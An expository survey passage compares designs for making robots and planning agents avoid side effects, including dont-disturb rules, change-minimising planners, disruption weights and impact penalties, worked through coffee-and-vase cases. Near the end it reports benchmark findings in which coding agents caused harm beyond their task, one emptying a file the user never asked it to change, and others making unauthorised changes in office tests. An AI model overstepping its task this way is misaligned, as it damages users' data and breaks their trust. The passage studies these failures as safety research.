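When people ask each other to hold all else equal, the choice of variables rarely causes trouble, because the listener supplies most of the phrase's meaning. If Anna asks a guest to make coffee and leave everything else as it is, the guest knows that he may use the beans and disturb the dust but should leave the vase intact. It wouldn't occur to him to keep fixed whether exactly one of "there is coffee" and "the vase is intact" is true.

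For a robot to understand "all else equal" as people do, its model would need variables for the things people care about and reasonably accurate predictions about them. The model would also need to represent which changes people ignore in different settings. For example, people care more about a vase on a shelf than the same vase in a recycling bin.

Klassen and his co-authors suggest building general-purpose knowledge bases of typical preferences and social norms, which planners could use to fill in what people leave out of the goals they give. Language models now provide much of this knowledge, but the unauthorised changes in the office tests of *Task Success Is Not Enough* suggest that an agent that has it may not act on it.

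The 2022 paper also describes a method in which the robot shows the user several different plans and lets her choose. Anna might recognise that one route goes past her vase and reject it, even if the robot's model has no variable for the vase. This takes more of her time, and it works only if she can foresee the damage from what the robot shows her.

People can agree on what matters without agreeing on what is good. Anna wants her vase intact and Bea wants hers broken, but both would say that a vase matters and a speck of dust does not. That is enough for the default rule to select the careful plan, so the robot needs much less than a full account of either woman's preferences. General knowledge helps less with things that matter only in one household. A torn envelope on the worktop looks like rubbish, but Anna may have written a phone number on the back.

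## Goals, planners and impact measures on the same cases

A robot that cannot guess what its owner takes for granted can still follow written rules. Three years after Wellman and Doyle redefined goals as preferences, Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed keeping the ordinary pass-or-fail goal and adding rules about what to leave alone. They imagined a software agent that is told to reduce disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They knew of Wellman and Doyle's later work on preferences, but worried that an agent looking for the best plan might have to examine every plan. The agent they proposed would accept any plan that reached the goal without breaking a rule.

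### Constraints and cleaning up

Under the stricter of their two rules, "dont-disturb", a protected condition that holds when the robot receives its order must still hold after every action in the plan. The rule forbids only new violations, so a robot told not to disturb "the vase is intact" need not mend a vase that is already broken. Dont-disturb rules can never contradict one another, because a robot that does nothing obeys all of them, as long as nothing else changes the world. A designer could protect both "the vase is intact" and "the vase is broken", and the robot would leave the vase as it found it.

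Before adding an action to its plan, the planner checks the action's effects against every rule. If it finds a conflict, it has four possible responses:

1. Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, keep the action.
2. Confront: if the effect occurs only under some condition, make sure the condition is false. For example, if the vase falls only when the robot hurries, slow down.
3. Evade: if the rule has an exception, satisfy it. The software agent may delete files that are backed up on tape, so it can copy a file to tape first.
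4. Refuse: otherwise, drop the action and look for another way.

If every way of reaching the goal breaks a dont-disturb rule, the robot declines the order. The milder rule, "restore", requires only that a condition be true again by the end of the plan, and the robot drops this rule if it cannot otherwise carry out the order. "Restore" suits things like closing drawers and hanging up phones.

The planner applies restore rules after it has found a plan for the goal, adding clean-up steps and abandoning any that prove impossible. This would not reliably protect the vase, because the planner might choose the quick route and only then discover that it cannot mend the vase, even though the careful route would not have broken it. Weld and Etzioni recognised this flaw but had not met it in the cases they examined, because most actions in kitchens and on computers are easy to undo. They reported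 no experiments, but calculated that the time to check an action grows in proportion to the number of its effects and the length of the rules.

They also asked how many eggs a robot may break to make an omelette. Telling the robot to use as few as possible would answer this, but it might then have to compare every plan, which they had set out to avoid.

### Counting changed facts

A designer using these rules has to think of the vase, or at least of fragile things in general. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) removes that requirement. Its simplest planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal while changing as few other facts as possible. It does this by adding bookkeeping steps to an ordinary cost-minimising planner. After reaching the goal, the planner must tick off every fact the goal does not mention, which costs 0 if the fact is unchanged and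 1 if it has changed. The robot's real actions cost 0, so the lowest-cost plan is the one with the fewest changes, however long it takes.

They also built two planners that consider other agents. One has a list of goals that others might pursue later, and is penalized for each goal that its plan makes impossible. To check this, it reaches its own goal, saves a copy of the resulting situation, and tries to reach each listed goal from there. The other is penalized when another agent's existing plan stops working, even if that agent could reach its goal some other way.

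In the example of the truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, an ordinary planner changed 17 facts besides the goal and blocked all three of the animals' listed goals. The planner that minimised changed facts changed 13 but still blocked all three goals. The planner that protected goals blocked only one.

In the 12 problems Klassen and colleagues tried, the number of changed facts was an unreliable guide to harm. In one storage problem, minimising changed facts reduced them from 14 to 10 and reduced blocked goals from two to none. In a problem from another standard domain, it reduced changed facts from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable. The goal-protecting planner left every listed goal reachable except the one in the truck problem. However, the researchers wrote the lists by hand and measured success by the same goals the planner was protecting,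 which makes this result less impressive.

Preventing side effects by minimising changed facts also took longer to compute, between 6 and 164 seconds, while the ordinary planner never took more than about half a second. The slowest case was a storage problem to which the researchers had added two irrelevant copies of each object. Without the copies, it took 7 seconds.

### Weighing changes against effort

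A planner that counts only changes will take any detour, however long, to avoid a single change. In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) therefore minimise the cost of the actions plus a weight times the number of facts that differ between the start and the end. In one of their satellite-scheduling problems, the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 9 and changed eight facts. With a high weight on changes, the planner found a plan that had a cost of 12 and changed three facts.

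The exact method counts the changes that remain at the end, so a robot that moves a chair and puts it back gets no extra penalty. A faster, approximate method penalizes each action as it happens, so the robot is penalized for moving the chair even if it puts it back. On 1,847 standard problems, an ordinary planner solved 948 within its time and memory limits. The approximate method solved 893 when changes and costs had equal weight, and the exact method never solved more than 138.

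In most of the problems that both methods could solve, the ordinary plan was no more disruptive than the new one. The exact method found a less disruptive plan in 10 to 37 per cent of cases, depending on the weight. This doesn't show that side effects are rare in practice because, as *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* points out, standard planning benchmarks assume that the goal already states everything anyone wants.

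### Five coffee errands

The following comparison gives the coffee errand to four designs:

- **Goal with the undominated rule.** The robot may take any plan that no available plan beats.
- **Goal with the default rule.** The robot may depart from the default outcome only for something that ranks above it.
- **Fewest changed facts.** The robot must fetch coffee if it can, and it changes as little else as possible, compared with the start.
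- **Impact penalty.** Coffee earns 10 points, and the robot loses 12 times the share of possible states that it puts out of reach, compared with doing nothing. This is the simplest version of relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

There are five cases, and each model records only the things mentioned:

1. The robot can take the careful plan or the quick one, which breaks the vase and earns the penalised robot one extra point.
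2. Making coffee uses a spoonful of beans. The robot could also throw the beans away.
3. The cat is about to knock over the vase. The robot can catch it and still fetch the coffee on time.
4. Ordinary coffee makes the owner alert for a few hours, and decaffeinated coffee doesn't. She likes the taste a little.
5. One route to the coffee breaks the vase, and the only other route breaks an empty bottle waiting for the recycling.

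| Case | Goal, undominated rule | Goal, default rule | Fewest changed facts | Impact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable breakage | careful or quick plan | careful plan | careful plan | careful plan |
| Beans | coffee or nothing | nothing | coffee | coffee |
| Vase about to fall | coffee, with or without a rescue | coffee with a broken vase | coffee with a rescued vase | coffee, with or without a rescue |
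| Alertness | ordinary or decaffeinated | decaffeinated | decaffeinated | ordinary or decaffeinated |
| Vase or bottle | either breakage, or nothing | nothing | either breakage | either breakage |

When the breakage is avoidable, only the undominated rule lets the robot break the vase. The planner takes the careful plan because it changes one fewer fact than the quick plan. The penalised robot also takes the careful plan, which scores 10. The quick plan scores 11 − 6 = 5 because it puts half the states out of reach.

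In the beans case, the robot with the default rule again does nothing. The planner that counts changes must choose a plan for coffee if one exists, so it makes coffee and uses a spoonful of beans. The penalised robot could do nothing, but it makes coffee because that scores higher. Its model allows three states, one of which has a full jar, and making coffee puts that state out of reach. The penalty is 12 × 1/3 = 4, leaving a score of 6. With a weight above 30 instead of 12, this robot would also do nothing.

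In the falling vase case, the vase breaks in the default outcome, so the only outcome that ranks above the default is coffee with a broken vase. A robot following the default rule therefore fetches the coffee and lets the vase fall. If the owner had thought of the vase, she could have prevented this by adding a second goal, an intact vase, all else equal. Coffee with a rescued vase would then rank highest.

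The planner compares the result with the start, when the vase was whole, so it catches the vase. For the same reason, it might stop a guest from eating the last biscuit. Weld and Etzioni, like Klassen and colleagues, avoid this problem by assuming that only the robot's own actions change the world, but here the cat changes it too. The penalised robot loses nothing by catching the vase, because a rescue puts no states out of reach, but it gains nothing either, so it would let the vase fall if the time taken to catch it lost the robot even a fraction of a point. Attainable utility preservation would discourage the rescue, because it also penalises gains in what the robot can do.

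In the alertness case, the default rule and the planner both lead to decaffeinated coffee, because they count the owner's alertness as an extra change. The planner would still bring ordinary coffee if nothing else were available, but the default rule would forbid it. The penalised robot is indifferent between the two, because her alertness wears off and every state can still be reached. If the penalty also counted the time needed to return to a state, this robot would choose decaffeinated coffee too.

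In the last case, breaking the vase and breaking the bottle each change one fact and put half the states out of reach. The planner therefore ranks the two routes equally, and so does the penalised robot, which scores 10 − 6 = 4 for both. If the route that breaks the vase were slightly quicker and speed earned points, the penalised robot would take it. The default rule protects both the vase and the bottle, so the robot doesn't get the coffee.

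Suppose the robot works for Anna, who wants ordinary coffee, would like her vase rescued, and is willing to lose the bottle. The undominated rule permits what she wants in all five cases but never guarantees it. The default rule gives her what she wants when the breakage is avoidable and forbids it in the other four. The planner gives her what she wants in three cases, and the penalty does so in two.

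The tally depends on the cases chosen. If the only route to the coffee went past her vase, the default rule would be the only one of the four designs sure to leave the vase intact. The undominated rule would permit breaking it, the planner would have to accept breaking it, and the penalised robot would score 4 for breaking it and 0 for staying put.

### Changes that have no size

These results differ partly because the bare goal doesn't measure how far apart two unranked outcomes are. Under the default rule, a missing spoonful of beans stops the agent from making coffee just as a broken vase does, because either one changes something besides the coffee. Better coffee would not help, because the goal doesn't measure how much better it is.

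A penalty measures every change in the same units as the reward. In the comparison above, the penalty for breaking the vase is 6 points, so the robot would break it for coffee worth 7 points but not for coffee worth 5. This trade-off lets the robot make coffee even though that uses beans, but it also means that a large enough reward will outweigh any finite penalty for damage. Even the automatic weighting used by Overman and Bayati depends on someone deciding what counts as a violation.

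The lack of sizes also matters when some damage is unavoidable. Suppose one route to the coffee breaks one cup and the only other route breaks ten. The coffee goal does not rank these outcomes, so if the owner orders the robot to go ahead anyway, the goal gives it no reason to break one cup instead of ten. The planner that counts changes and a robot with the reachability penalty would each break only one.

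A design can set priorities without measuring everything on one scale. Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb rules above the order an agent is given and restore rules below it, so no order is important enough to justify breaking a dont-disturb rule. They left open whether an agent could handle trade-offs without heavy computation.

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) describe their method, which puts the task first but allows some "slack", the amount of task performance that the robot may give up to reduce side effects. If the owner allows a two-minute delay, the robot takes the careful route when it adds one minute, but breaks the vase when that route adds three. Saisubramanian and colleagues advise against the method where side effects could be dangerous, because the task takes priority.

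### What the designer still has to supply

Three of the four designs need a state to compare outcomes with. The default rule uses the outcome of doing nothing, the planner uses the starting state, and the designer of a penalty has to choose. The undominated rule only compares the available plans with each other, but it does not protect the vase. The falling vase shows how much the choice of state matters, and neither state suits every case. Doing nothing is the wrong standard if the owner wants the vase rescued, while a guest who wants to eat a biscuit does not want it kept in its starting state.

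Weld and Etzioni considered extending their rules to changes made by other people. The robot would then clean up after everyone and try to stop anyone from breaking a dont-disturb rule. They expected users to find this "extremely annoying". The robot would not know what other people were trying to do, and might tidy away their work before they had finished.

All four designs also depend on a list of variables. Pozanco and colleagues record a truck's position as a separate fact for each place, so moving the truck changes two facts. If a kitchen robot's model recorded positions the same way but used a single fact for the vase, a planner that minimized the number of changed facts would break the vase rather than finish its errand in a different spot.

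Even with a sensible list and a suitable comparison, none of the four designs provides a way to determine that the vase matters more than the bottle. The same difficulty arises in tests of language models. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that write and run code. In one task, the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. One agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. Programs often empty files for good reasons, so counting changed files would not have identified the damage. The researchers had a language model write a separate test of harm for each task, because which changes are harmful depends on the task.

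The agents completed 95.1 per cent of the 150 tasks on average, but in 58.2 per cent of all tasks they both succeeded and caused the harm in question. These figures don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use, because the benchmark kept only tasks where a language model had reworded the request until another agent completed the task and did harm. In the office tests of *Task Success Is Not Enough*, about half of the runs with an unauthorised change included one visible outside the organisation.

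A designer can tell the robot that the vase matters more, either with a dont-disturb rule or by giving the vase more weight in the count of changes. Pozanco and colleagues weighted all facts equally but would like users to be able to set the weights. The goal-protecting planner doesn't need to be told to protect the vase. If its list of other people's goals includes having flowers in the vase, it will break the bottle instead.

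This planner also covers a harm that penalties based on the robot's own abilities miss. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter people can't. They also warn that a robot trying to keep the listed goals achievable might disrupt its surroundings further and make other goals impossible.
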